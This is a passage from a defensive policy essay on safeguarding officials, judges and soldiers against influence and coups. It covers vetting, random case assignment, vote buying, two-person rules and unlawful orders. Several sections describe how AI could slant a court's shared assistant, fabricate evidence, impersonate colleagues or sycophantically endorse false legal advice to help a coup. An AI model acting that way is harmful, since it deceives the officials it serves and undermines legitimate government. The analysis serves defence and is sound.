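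Neither method has a published record of predicting whether an official will betray a duty. Someone who falls for a fake lottery may still be very hard to persuade to break the law. A colonel who changes her mind about housing policy after hearing good evidence has done nothing wrong, and a chatbot test that counted every change of mind as weakness would reward stubborn officers. Such a test would be even worse for judges and legislators, whose work requires them to listen. Because few officials betray their office, most of the people flagged by a score would be loyal, which is also a problem with the polygraph.

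A file of officers' susceptibility scores would be dangerous if stolen. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. The records included Standard Form 86 questionnaires, some interview findings and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. A thief still had to read them to work out who was vulnerable, which language models now make much easier. A file of susceptibility scores would already rank officers by how easily they could be influenced, and might also note which kind of argument worked on each. The harm would be hard to undo, because officers can't easily change their temperament.

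A leader planning to misuse the army would also find the list useful, since he could promote the officers who scored as easiest to influence. It is safer to test procedures than individual officers. An army could send fake orders to a whole unit during an exercise and count how many people confirmed them through a second channel, without recording names.

### The ambassador UK vetting officers advised against

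Vetting officers can also reach a clear view, and the government may still not follow it. In Britain, UK Security Vetting (UKSV) investigates candidates for most departments. Its most thorough check, developed vetting, covers money, business connections and sexual history, according to Elliott's *Peter Mandelson failed security vetting before US role*. Mandelson, a former cabinet minister, became ambassador to Washington in February 2025. He was not a gatekeeper, but officials have had to describe his vetting in unusual detail.

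Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced Mandelson's appointment on 20 December 2024, before the vetting. Officials then discussed whether Mandelson needed vetting at all, because by convention members of the House of Lords don't. Olly Robbins, who became head of the Foreign Office in January 2025, said the Cabinet Office had thought it unnecessary and the Foreign Office had to insist, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 21 April. Two days later, Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, gave a milder account, saying the emails she had seen showed a reasonable discussion in which a government security official recommended vetting (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

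On 28 January 2025 UKSV sent the Foreign Office a summary of about ten pages. It recommended against clearance, according to an official email described in Solicitors Journal's *Peter Mandelson’s vetting decision raises concerns*. Robbins never read the summary. His security director briefed him orally the next day, and Robbins remembers hearing that the case was borderline, that UKSV was leaning towards refusal and that the department could manage the risks. The Foreign Office granted the clearance.

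Robbins denies that this overruled UKSV, and formally he is right, because UKSV only makes a recommendation to the Foreign Office, which then decides, as Little confirmed. Some departments have to accept UKSV's recommendations. The Ministry of Defence doesn't have the Foreign Office's arrangement, so a minister who wanted a particular general in a post apparently couldn't rely on the same discretion.

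By late January, it was very hard to refuse Mandelson clearance because the King had been told of the appointment and Washington had accepted him. Robbins said the prime minister's office kept asking when the clearance would come and showed no interest in whether it would be granted. Starmer has denied that his office applied pressure, according to The Straits Times' *Mandelson appointment as US envoy ‘disastrous’ for Britain*.

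The decision also left few details for anyone to check. Little said the record listed some mitigations (steps to reduce the risks) but not the risks themselves. In July 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee reported that it had found no evidence of what the mitigations were. In November its chair was still asking which meetings Mandelson had been kept out of (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers*, 2026).

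None of this proves that UKSV foresaw the scandal. Starmer dismissed Mandelson in September 2025 over his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Robbins says he was told that UKSV's concerns were about something else. Robbins also had a serious reason for keeping the file closed, because candidates will admit embarrassing things only if they trust that very few people will find out. But an official who goes against a recommendation should at least read it and write down why. A reviewer with the right clearance could then compare the recommendation with the official's reasons without publishing either.

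The government has promised not to announce diplomatic appointments until vetting is complete, according to the Cabinet Office's *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime*. That should remove much of the pressure. The government left wider changes to a review by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, which was still unpublished in mid-October, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026) records that when a member of parliament asked how many people had received vetted posts against UKSV's advice in five years, the minister gave no number.

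### Clearances as reward and punishment

An American president has much more freedom over security clearances than a British permanent secretary. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an outside board could not review the reasons for denying one. Courts have since been reluctant to review such decisions.

President Trump has used the power to revoke clearances against critics. In January 2025 he revoked those of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. In March he did the same to Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, two New York officials who had brought cases against him, and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances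 of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicising intelligence. Trump's defenders can point out that Biden cut off Trump's intelligence briefings in 2021. Former officials have no automatic right to classified information, but Zaid needed his clearance to represent clients, and serving officials need theirs to keep their jobs.

Zaid sued, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore his access. The order took effect in January 2026. Ali objected that the government had taken away Zaid's clearance as punishment and without the individual review it normally gives people. He didn't decide whether Zaid deserved a clearance. A court can address retaliation in this way without doing the adjudicator's job.

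A government can also relax vetting for people it likes. In January 2025, Trump authorised up to six months of interim Top Secret access for new staff because full investigations take so long. A Homeland Security News Wire essay cites a report by the broadcaster MS NOW that Natalie Harp, an aide close to Trump, held her White House job for over a year without a full investigation and several times declined to begin one. She submitted the forms after colleagues raised concerns and Trump stepped in, and has since received a clearance. The essay argues that a president may knowingly take a risk on someone he trusts, but should find out what the risk is.

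Polygraphs can serve the same purpose. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the FBI had asked some senior employees during polygraph tests whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. Leaders could use questions like this to identify people who might refuse them, even though the test is meant to find people who might betray the country.

A military officer who loses a clearance can lose a command almost overnight, without the hearing that a court-martial would require. A 1995 executive order entitles most people to written reasons and an appeal to a panel of at least three, but a president can set aside his predecessors' orders. Congress has given whistleblowers stronger protection by forbidding agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. Whistleblowers appeal to inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, but Trump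 dismissed about 17 inspectors general in his first week back in office.

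## Panels, random case assignment and two-person rules

Vetting misses some officials who later give in to pressure, and a leader can use it against officials who resist. States therefore also limit what one official can do alone. Appeals courts decide in panels, many courts assign cases to judges at random, and armed forces require two people to handle a nuclear weapon.

### When several judges are safer than one

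Suppose a governor wants a court to uphold emergency powers that the law doesn't give him, and his influence campaign has a 20% chance of swaying any judge it targets. If one judge decides the case, he has a 20% chance of winning. On a panel of three, he needs two votes. If the campaign works or fails on each judge independently, his chance is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 (exactly two judges) plus 0.2³ (all three), or about 10%. On a court of nine, he needs five votes, and his chance falls to about 2%.

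| Chance of swaying each judge | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, independently | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.6, independently | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 0.2, but one message sways all or none | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If each member independently has a 0.6 chance of being swayed, a larger panel is more likely to be swayed than a smaller one, because a majority vote amplifies the members' likely response. If one message sways everyone or no one, size makes no difference. A panel therefore protects a decision only if its members are individually hard to sway and don't all fail for the same reason.

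An attacker may need to sway only one judge on a panel. If eight of nine judges are sure to split 4–4, the ninth decides the case, and the attacker's chance of success is back to 20%. He could identify that judge using profiles built from the judges' past rulings.

An AI system that argues with all nine judges separately may persuade some and not others, since each has her own doubts. But it could use what worked on one judge to approach the next, or tell each that the others already agree. There seems to be no experiment on how much this would link their votes. Approaching every judge also makes the attacker more likely to be caught. If each judge independently has a 30% chance of noticing and reporting the attempt, the chance that at least one does is about 96%.

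An AI assistant that advises every judge is a greater threat to independence, as in Forethought's scenario of an army with a single adviser. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has slanted the court's shared assistant enough to sway all nine judges, and that otherwise each judge faces the same independent 20% risk as before. The governor's chance rises from 2% to about 7%, most of which comes from the assistant. Adding judges would hardly reduce that chance, but it would help to have some of them use a different tool or read the record unaided.

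### How judges on a panel influence one another

Judges on a panel discuss cases, so their votes are never fully independent. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Lisa Ellman, 2004) studied three-judge panels in the United States. In many areas of law, judges appointed by a Republican president voted more conservatively when they sat with two other Republican appointees and more liberally when they sat with two Democratic appointees. Democratic appointees shifted in the same way. On abortion and the death penalty, judges kept to their own views whoever sat with them.

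*Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin, 2010) compared similar cases in 13 areas of law. It found a consistent effect of judges' sex only in sex discrimination cases, where male judges were more likely to rule for the person alleging discrimination if a woman was on the panel.

One potential dissenter can also keep a majority to the law. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller (1998) studied a rule that judges should defer to government agencies. When the rule went against the majority's probable preference, panels followed it about twice as often if one judge came from the other party. They suggest that this judge is a potential whistleblower, who could expose the majority in a dissent.

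These studies cover real rulings by serving judges, but they concern ordinary differences in outlook. A bribed or deceived judge might sway her colleagues in the same way, or they might talk her out of her position.

### Buying three votes for three dollars

Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, showed mathematically that bribing a committee can cost almost nothing if the briber can see how each member voted, so a committee isn't always more expensive to bribe than one person.

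Suppose three officials vote on a plan that each would pay $100,000 to prevent. An official deciding alone would want at least $100,000 to approve it. With three, a briber privately offers each $1 for a yes vote, plus $100,000 if that vote is pivotal, meaning the plan would have failed without it. The table shows what one official gains or loses.

| How the other two vote | She votes no | She votes yes |
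|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | $1 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | −$100,000 + $100,001 = $1 |
| Both yes | −$100,000 | −$99,999 |

Whatever the others do, she is a dollar better off voting yes. The others reason the same way, and the plan passes 3–0. No single vote decided the outcome, so the briber owes only $3. Promising one another to vote no wouldn't protect the officials, because each would still gain a dollar by breaking the promise.

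The trick fails under a unanimity rule, because every yes vote is pivotal and the price rises to $300,000. It also fails under a secret ballot, because the briber can pay only for the overall result and has to compensate two officials in full, at about $200,000.

Secrecy also prevents the public from punishing officials who voted yes. In Dal Bó's model, a public vote is cheaper to buy than a secret one unless being seen to vote yes harms an official at least twice as much as the plan itself does. He therefore recommends secrecy except where officials face strong pressure from well-informed constituents. That exception supports public votes in many legislatures. American appeals judges put their names to opinions and dissents, while the EU Court of Justice issues one judgment without revealing who disagreed.

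Repeated dealings can help either those seeking influence or the officials they target. A company that lobbies the same legislature for decades can earn a reputation for paying, which makes its promises believable. Officials who serve together for years can punish a colleague who takes the money, and political parties can do so more systematically.

*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) models a briber who publicly offers small sums to a large majority of a committee. Each member accepts because he expects the proposal to pass anyway. In this model, larger committees cost less to bribe, while a higher majority requirement and more diverse views among members raise the cost.

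Neither paper documents a real committee being bought this way, and a judge with a conscience would want far more than a dollar. Dal Bó points out that complicated offers are hard to communicate quickly and safely. An AI intermediary could explain a separate offer to each official in private, but it would still have to convince them that the briber would pay.

### Drawing the judge by lot

A litigant who has captured 2 of a court's 40 judges can always get one of them if he can choose who hears his case. If the court assigns a single judge at random, he gets a captured judge in 5% of cases. If it draws a panel of three at random, the two captured judges form a majority in only about 0.4% of cases.

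A litigant can improve his odds of drawing a captured judge by filing the same case repeatedly under different names and dropping the ones that go to other judges. Ten attempts would give him a 40% chance. Courts can prevent this by sending similar cases to the judge who drew the first one. Random assignment also gives no protection after the draw, when everyone knows which judge to target. The US appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reduces that risk by naming its panels only on the morning of the hearing.

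Most of the 94 US federal district courts assign judges at random, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Judicial Conference issues policy regarding random assignment of judges* (2024). But some give a case to a judge in the division where the plaintiff files it, and some divisions have only one judge. In November 2022 opponents of abortion sued to overturn federal approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. They filed in Amarillo, Texas, where Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk heard nearly all civil cases. He suspended the approval in April 2023. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the case in 2024 because the plaintiffs had no right to bring it.

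Lawyers call this practice judge-shopping. It usually means picking a judge whose known views suit the case, and nothing suggests that anyone had captured Kacsmaryk. But someone who had captured a judge could steer cases to that judge in the same way.

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, tried to limit judge-shopping. In *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts*, Van Tatenhove (2024) advised courts to draw the judge from the whole district when a civil case seeks to block or compel enforcement of a state law statewide or a federal law nationwide. The policy also covers executive orders. According to the judiciary's website, U.S. Courts, having a courthouse nearby matters less when a ruling could affect a whole state or country. The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* says courts can also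 have the judge in a single-judge division share cases with judges elsewhere.

Judges and conservative lawmakers objected, and the Conference said it could not force district courts to comply, according to the ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*. Other critics said the policy seemed to focus on political cases (Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024)). The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, declined to change its case assignment system. Senate Democrats introduced a bill to make the policy binding, but Brookings' *Effort to curb judge-shopping at the federal courts explained* (2024) predicted that courts would adopt the policy selectively.

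The policy doesn't cover search warrants. Police who know which judge is on duty each night may be able to wait for the one they prefer.

### Poland's disputed draw

Poland has used a computer system (SLPS) to assign judges to cases at random since January 2018. The justice ministry built it, so the government designed the draw for cases in which it may have an interest. In some politically sensitive trials, the system reportedly picked the same judge several times (Moje Państwo Foundation, *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!*, 2021). The foundation fought the ministry in court for four years to see the algorithm. Poland's Supreme Administrative Court accepted that the algorithm could be public information (DELab UW, *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*). The government now publishes a technical description (gov.pl, *Dokumentacja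 analityczna*, 2025) but not the source code.

A later dispute began when a Warsaw judge moved to another division of her court. At her request, the court's governing body released her from 100 cases without giving reasons, and the system drew new judges for them. One judge received 56 of the cases while others got few or none, according to Polsat News' *Rzecznik TSUE ocenił decyzję polskiego sądu. "Narusza prawo UE"* (2026). The judge who received the 56 cases complained about the workload and lost. The EU Court of Justice then had to decide whether a court formed in this way was an independent tribunal.

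The lopsided result doesn't prove manipulation, because a program that evens out workloads might send more cases to a judge who had few. But outsiders can't tell workload balancing from manipulation unless they can see how the program weighted each judge.

Dean Spielmann, an advocate general who advises the EU court, thought that releasing the first judge from the cases without fixed criteria or reasons broke EU law. Her agreement did not change his view, because her superiors could have pressured her. He considered the published algorithm and reports of each draw transparent enough without the source code. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* points out that a random draw after an improper removal can make the whole change of judge look random.

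On 15 October 2026 the court ruled that judges chosen in such a redraw form an independent tribunal, even if they have no specific way to challenge the reassignment. It also said the system should follow transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and outside interference, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026).

Poland reduced the role of chance in assigning judges as part of a wider fight over the courts. In September 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, signed an ordinance under which the computer randomly draws only the lead judge of a three-judge panel. The head of the court division picks the other two, following a set procedure. Żurek, citing IT specialists, argued that one person in the ministry could decide who got which case under the old system (300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025)).

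Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) objects that the ministry selects the heads of courts, who would now control most panel seats. The official who oversaw the system's launch argues similarly in Brussels Signal's *In Tusk’s Poland, justice isn’t blind* (2025), though he is defending his own work. Arithmetic supports their concern, because if 2 of 40 judges are captured, a division head who knows which two could put both on every panel unless the procedure prevents it.

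A draw that outsiders can verify needs four things:

1. Before the draw, the court publishes the rules, the eligible judges and any workload weights, and gives each case a number that nobody can change.
2. The random number comes from a source that the court can't control or predict, such as a public lottery held at a time announced in advance.
3. The court publishes the random number and the result, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.
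4. The court records every exclusion, redraw and later transfer, with the reason and the name of the person who ordered it.

Publishing the source code helps experts find mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the court ran that code, or ran it only once.

### Two people and a nuclear weapon

The US two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check a launch order against sealed codes and turn their keys together, at stations too far apart for one person to operate both. A crew in another control centre normally also has to send a launch command.

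The armed forces also screen these officers under the Personnel Reliability Program, which goes beyond an ordinary security clearance. It covers their physical and mental health, drinking and behaviour at work. Supervisors and colleagues must report changes, and a commander can take someone off nuclear duty at once.

Screening makes each officer harder to sway, but it can't guarantee that two officers will act independently. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. They had all passed the screening, yet few reported their colleagues.

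Two officers can also believe the same false information. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack. A second officer looking at the same screen would have seen the same missiles. Officers found out the attack was false by checking radar and satellite data from separate systems.

### Delay, deadlock and diffused blame

Requiring two people to agree makes a wrongful act harder but a rightful one easier to block. If a plotter has a 20% chance of swaying each of two officers independently, his chance of getting both to launch an attack is only 4%. But if troops need both officers' consent to defend parliament, he can block them by swaying either one, and his chance of doing so is 36%. Armies should therefore require shared consent for steps that are more dangerous to take wrongly than to miss, and let one officer order protective measures.

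Poland had an extreme version of this problem in the 17th and 18th centuries, when any single member of its parliament could halt the session and foreign powers paid members to do so.

Shared control can also make each person less careful, because people who expect a colleague to catch a mistake may not look for it themselves. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews should each have checked the missiles, but nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. Shared control also makes it harder to establish afterwards who was responsible. This is easier if each person records a separate check, with reasons where judgment is involved.

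No second person has to approve a US president's decision to use nuclear weapons, mainly because getting approval could take too long. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, which might leave the president only a few minutes to decide. He would normally consult advisers, but none of them, including the defence secretary, can veto his decision. Officers at the Pentagon use a code from a card he carries to confirm that the order is his, then send it to the crews, who follow the two-person rule. Although that rule can stop a rogue officer from launching a missile, it doesn't protect against an order from a president whom someone has deceived.

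The argument from speed is much weaker when the United States would strike first, since there may be time for a second opinion. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before a first strike, but Congress has not passed such a law. Defenders of the present system can reply that an unelected official with a veto could overrule the elected commander-in-chief, and that an enemy would then have a reason to target that official. Currently, officers who receive a president's launch order can stop it only by refusing to carry it out.

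## The military duty to refuse unlawful orders

An officer can go to prison for refusing an order that a court later finds lawful, or for obeying one that was plainly criminal. She often has to choose quickly, without a lawyer, knowing only what her superiors have told her.

### What American law requires

American troops must obey lawful orders. Deliberately disobeying a superior officer can bring up to five years in prison, or a death sentence in wartime. An order is lawful if it serves a military purpose, comes from someone with the authority to give it and doesn't conflict with the Constitution or other law. Military courts presume an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime.

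Obeying orders is no defence if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Lawyers call such an order manifestly unlawful, and the standard example is an order to shoot a prisoner. Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* is by a former army lawyer who told thousands of soldiers in briefings that they had an obligation to refuse orders like that.

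Many orders are harder to judge. A deployment might be illegal because the president misread a statute, which no sergeant could be expected to notice. A soldier who obeys such an order is usually safe, but one who refuses risks punishment if a judge finds the order lawful. In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia on a mission to Macedonia because he thought the order was illegal. The military judge ruled the order lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge.

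POGO's *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, a fact sheet from an American watchdog group, states that the chain of command that gave the order also leads the prosecution of anyone who refuses it. Maurer (2026) argues in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* that without a clear definition, commanders risk giving unlawful orders and troops risk obeying them. A definition would help with common cases, though a leader with good lawyers could word an order to fall just outside it.

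### Germany's citizen in uniform

When West Germany created a new army in 1955, its founders wanted soldiers who could not excuse crimes by pointing to their orders, as many had after the Nazi period. Their ideal was the "citizen in uniform", a soldier who keeps a citizen's rights and conscience and understands why he obeys.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a soldier may ignore | Unlawful orders, at the soldier's own risk | Orders that violate human dignity or serve no official purpose |
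| Orders a soldier must refuse | Manifestly unlawful orders | Orders that would involve committing a crime |
| When a soldier is guilty for obeying | The soldier knew the order was unlawful, or an ordinary person would have known | The soldier knew it was a crime, or this was obvious from the facts the soldier had |
| Refusing because of a mistake about the law | Generally no defence | An excuse only if the mistake was unavoidable and the soldier couldn't reasonably have filed a complaint instead |
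| Help outside the chain of command | Inspectors general and members of Congress | A parliamentary commissioner whom any soldier can contact directly |

German courts have also protected refusals that the law on military orders alone might not cover. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to work on a military software project because he feared it would support the American invasion of Iraq. Germany's highest administrative court ruled in 2005 that freedom of conscience protected him. This raises the worry that an army can't function if every officer may refuse any task on grounds of conscience.

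### Staying out of politics

Soldiers have a separate duty to stay politically neutral. An officer may vote, but she must serve governments of either party equally well and not lend the army's prestige to either party. She can breach this duty even when no one has given an unlawful order. In June 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, walked in combat uniform with President Trump through an area that police had just cleared of protesters. Milley later apologised for creating the impression that the military was involved in domestic politics.

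Political neutrality and the duty to refuse unlawful orders can conflict when an elected leader gives an order whose legality the political parties dispute. Suppose a president sends troops to a city run by his opponents, and his party calls this law enforcement while the other party calls it illegal. An officer who refuses appears to side with the opposition, but if she obeys, she may be helping the president break the law.

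An officer has to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, because neutrality doesn't excuse a crime. If the order's lawfulness is disputed, neutrality is a good reason to obey while the courts decide, as long as the harm can be undone. She can also ask whether she would refuse the same order from a president she had voted for.

In YouGov's *Military Orders* (2025), a survey of 1,108 American adults, between 54% and 58% said a service member should not follow an order he or she believed to be illegal, whether it came from George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Trump or Joe Biden. Respondents agreed much less about whether Trump had actually issued illegal military orders: 40% said he had, 26% said he hadn't and 35% weren't sure.

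### The video and Senator Kelly

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence services, released a video telling troops, "You can refuse illegal orders." The statement is legally accurate, but they didn't say which orders they meant. The video appeared while military officials and allies were questioning American strikes on suspected drug boats (Cole, 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*). States and cities were also challenging Trump's National Guard deployments in court. Critics thought the vague wording could confuse troops about which orders to obey. Trump called the video seditious behaviour "punishable by death".

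Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pursued only one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. Hegseth said Kelly was the only one formally retired from the military and therefore under the Pentagon's jurisdiction, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. On 5 January 2026 Hegseth censured Kelly for his public statements since June 2025, including the video. He cited the military offences of conduct unbecoming an officer and harming good order and discipline, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?*. He also began proceedings that could reduce Kelly's rank and pension, and warned him he might face prosecution if he continued.

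Kelly sued a week later. On 10 February a grand jury in Washington refused to indict the six lawmakers. On 12 February Judge Richard Leon barred Hegseth from enforcing the censure or continuing the proceedings. In *Kelly v. Hegseth* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), he reasoned that courts allow limits on serving troops' speech because armed forces depend on obedience and discipline. No court had extended those limits to retired officers, let alone to one who oversees the military as a senator. Leon's order is preliminary and based only on free speech, so he didn't decide whether any military order was illegal.

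Hegseth appealed. At the hearing in May 2026, two of the three judges pointed out that the military academies teach the same rule, while the third seemed somewhat sympathetic to the government. The appeal was still pending in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

While Judge Leon's order stands, retired officers have some protection when they explain the law to troops, who would otherwise hear about it mainly from their superiors. Serving officers have much less protection because, as Rizzo notes in *Judge halts Hegseth's bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*, the military can still punish active-duty members for comments it considers insubordinate.

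### What American troops say they would do

The University of Massachusetts' Human Security Lab surveyed 818 active-duty American service members in June 2025. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% understood that they had a duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them. Only 9% said they would obey any order. *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (Asia Times, 2025), an article by the researchers, reports that just over 40% gave specific examples of orders they would have to disobey. The most common example was an order to harm civilians, which 26% mentioned without prompting.

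The answers to specific scenarios were less reassuring. Katie Couric Media's *Just Follow Orders or Obey the Law?* reports that 69% of troops said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city when that was the first question. The share was 56% among troops who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. In another scenario, reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

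These results suggest that many troops accept the duty in general but don't think of it when they consider a particular order. A reminder takes little effort, so armies have good reason to give one before a deployment. However, if the sequence of the questions can change this many answers, a persuader might change them too. The survey didn't test how troops respond when someone assures them that an unlawful order is legal.

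The survey is also weak evidence of what troops would do. They answered hypothetical questions in which the facts were clear, no commander was waiting for a reply and refusing had no consequences. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, says that whether troops would disobey is "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korea offers much better evidence about behaviour. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, claiming he had to protect the country from pro-North Korean forces. A military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly could still vote to end martial law, so Yoon's plan depended on preventing that vote.

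Many soldiers set out without knowing why. Some later said they had expected a North Korean provocation or an exercise. When they reached the Assembly, they found legislators, staff and a crowd of unarmed citizens.

Some units did what their commanders asked. Special forces broke windows to get into the Assembly building, and military intelligence officers entered the National Election Commission and photographed its servers. Others delayed or refused:

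- Colonel Kim Moon-sang, at the command that defends the capital, held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him why they needed to enter restricted airspace.
- Lawyers at the counterintelligence command objected to seizing the election commission's servers, and the teams sent to do it stopped short of the building.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his commander told him to bring legislators out of the Assembly. He told reinforcements to wait at a bridge instead of crossing into the district.
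- Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, who led a special forces battalion, testified that he didn't pass on an order to drag legislators out. He told the court that it could punish him for insubordination, because then his men would be guilty of neither insubordination nor insurrection.

Their superiors were also divided. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and pull out the people inside before enough legislators arrived to vote. Yoon denied this. Kwak sent troops to the Assembly but didn't carry out that instruction. Prosecutors still charged him over his part in the operation.

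At about 1 a.m., 190 legislators voted unanimously to end martial law. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. It found that he had ordered commanders to remove legislators and that no emergency had justified martial law. It credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. In February 2026 a trial court found that using troops to paralyse the Assembly was insurrection and sentenced Yoon to life in prison. He appealed.

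Few of these officers openly declared an order illegal. Most asked for a reason, waited or left out an instruction. That was enough because Yoon had only a couple of hours, and because the troops could see they were facing legislators and not North Korean agents. No AI was involved, and it is impossible to know how the same officers would have acted if their phones had been full of convincing reports of an attack.

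### A massacre and a mutiny

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam. At the briefing the day before, officers had said that civilians would have left for the market by early morning, so anyone still there would be an enemy fighter or sympathiser. The soldiers could see that they were shooting women, children and infants, but only some refused to take part. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and arranged their rescue.

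Lieutenant William Calley said he had been following his captain's orders, which the captain denied. A court-martial convicted Calley of murder in 1971, and the military appeals court upheld the conviction because an ordinary person would have known such an order was illegal. He served less than four years, mostly under house arrest, and no one else was convicted.

Soldiers can also refuse for reasons that have little to do with the law. In March 1914 the elected British government was preparing for armed resistance in Ulster to its plan for Irish self-government. At the Curragh, an army camp near Dublin, Brigadier Hubert Gough and most of his cavalry officers said they would rather be dismissed than march north. Many sympathised with the unionists who opposed the plan, and their commander in Ireland, Sir Arthur Paget, had exaggerated how close they were to fighting. The war minister gave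 Gough a written assurance that the army wouldn't be used to crush opposition to the plan. The cabinet disowned it and the minister resigned, but the officers kept their posts.

### How a campaign could prevent a refusal

Suppose a major gets an order to close the roads around parliament tonight, and a call through a second channel confirms that it is authentic. The order is lawful if there is a bomb in the building, but part of a coup if the president wants to stop a vote. The wording is the same in both cases, so she can judge the order only if she knows the facts.

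An officer who follows events on a screen depends on whoever supplies the information, unlike the soldiers at My Lai, who could see what was happening. An influence campaign could exploit this by feeding her false evidence. AI tools can generate a video of an explosion, panicked posts from invented residents and an intelligence summary that matches both. A plotter could also divide an illegal operation into tasks that look ordinary, so that one unit closes roads, another cuts power and a third escorts "suspects" whose names it doesn't know.

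False information also weakens the legal incentive to refuse an unlawful order. American and German courts both consider what the soldier knew, so a major who honestly believes the bomb exists will probably not be guilty of anything.

Legal advice can be false too. Minnesota Lawyer (2025) notes that troops aren't trained in legal nuances and are conditioned to obey. A confident memo that cites real statutes could therefore easily reassure the major, and a sycophantic AI assistant might agree with the memo. A military lawyer is a better source, but a leader may be able to replace the lawyers. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and air force, saying he didn't want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Access to a lawyer outside the chain of command would help, but troops would need the lawyer's phone number before the crisis, because an impostor could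 set up a fake advice line.

The third kind of deception concerns her colleagues. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh describes how plotters exploit soldiers' wish to avoid fighting one another by making a coup look already won. They seize radio stations and announce that the generals support them, or they gather senior officers, say that everyone present has agreed to the coup and wait for objections, while each officer takes the others' silence as agreement.

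Everyone who listens to a radio broadcast hears the same story, which officers can compare with what they see. An AI-run campaign could send each commander a separate message, in the voice of a friend from another unit, saying that the friend's troops have already obeyed the order. A commander who called the friend back would discover the lie, and armies could make such calls easier by giving commanders a direct way to reach one another that no single headquarters can switch off.

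The same methods could make officers refuse a lawful order. If the government told the major to protect parliament, a campaign could convince her that the order was illegal and that most of her colleagues had already refused. Training that only encourages refusal would leave her more vulnerable to such a campaign. It would be better to teach her to ask what the order is for, what law authorises it and who else has received it. For operations against a parliament, court or election office, an army could require commanders to answer these questions in writing. Commanders could still lie, but their signed answers would give investigators evidence against them.

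### Machines that don't refuse

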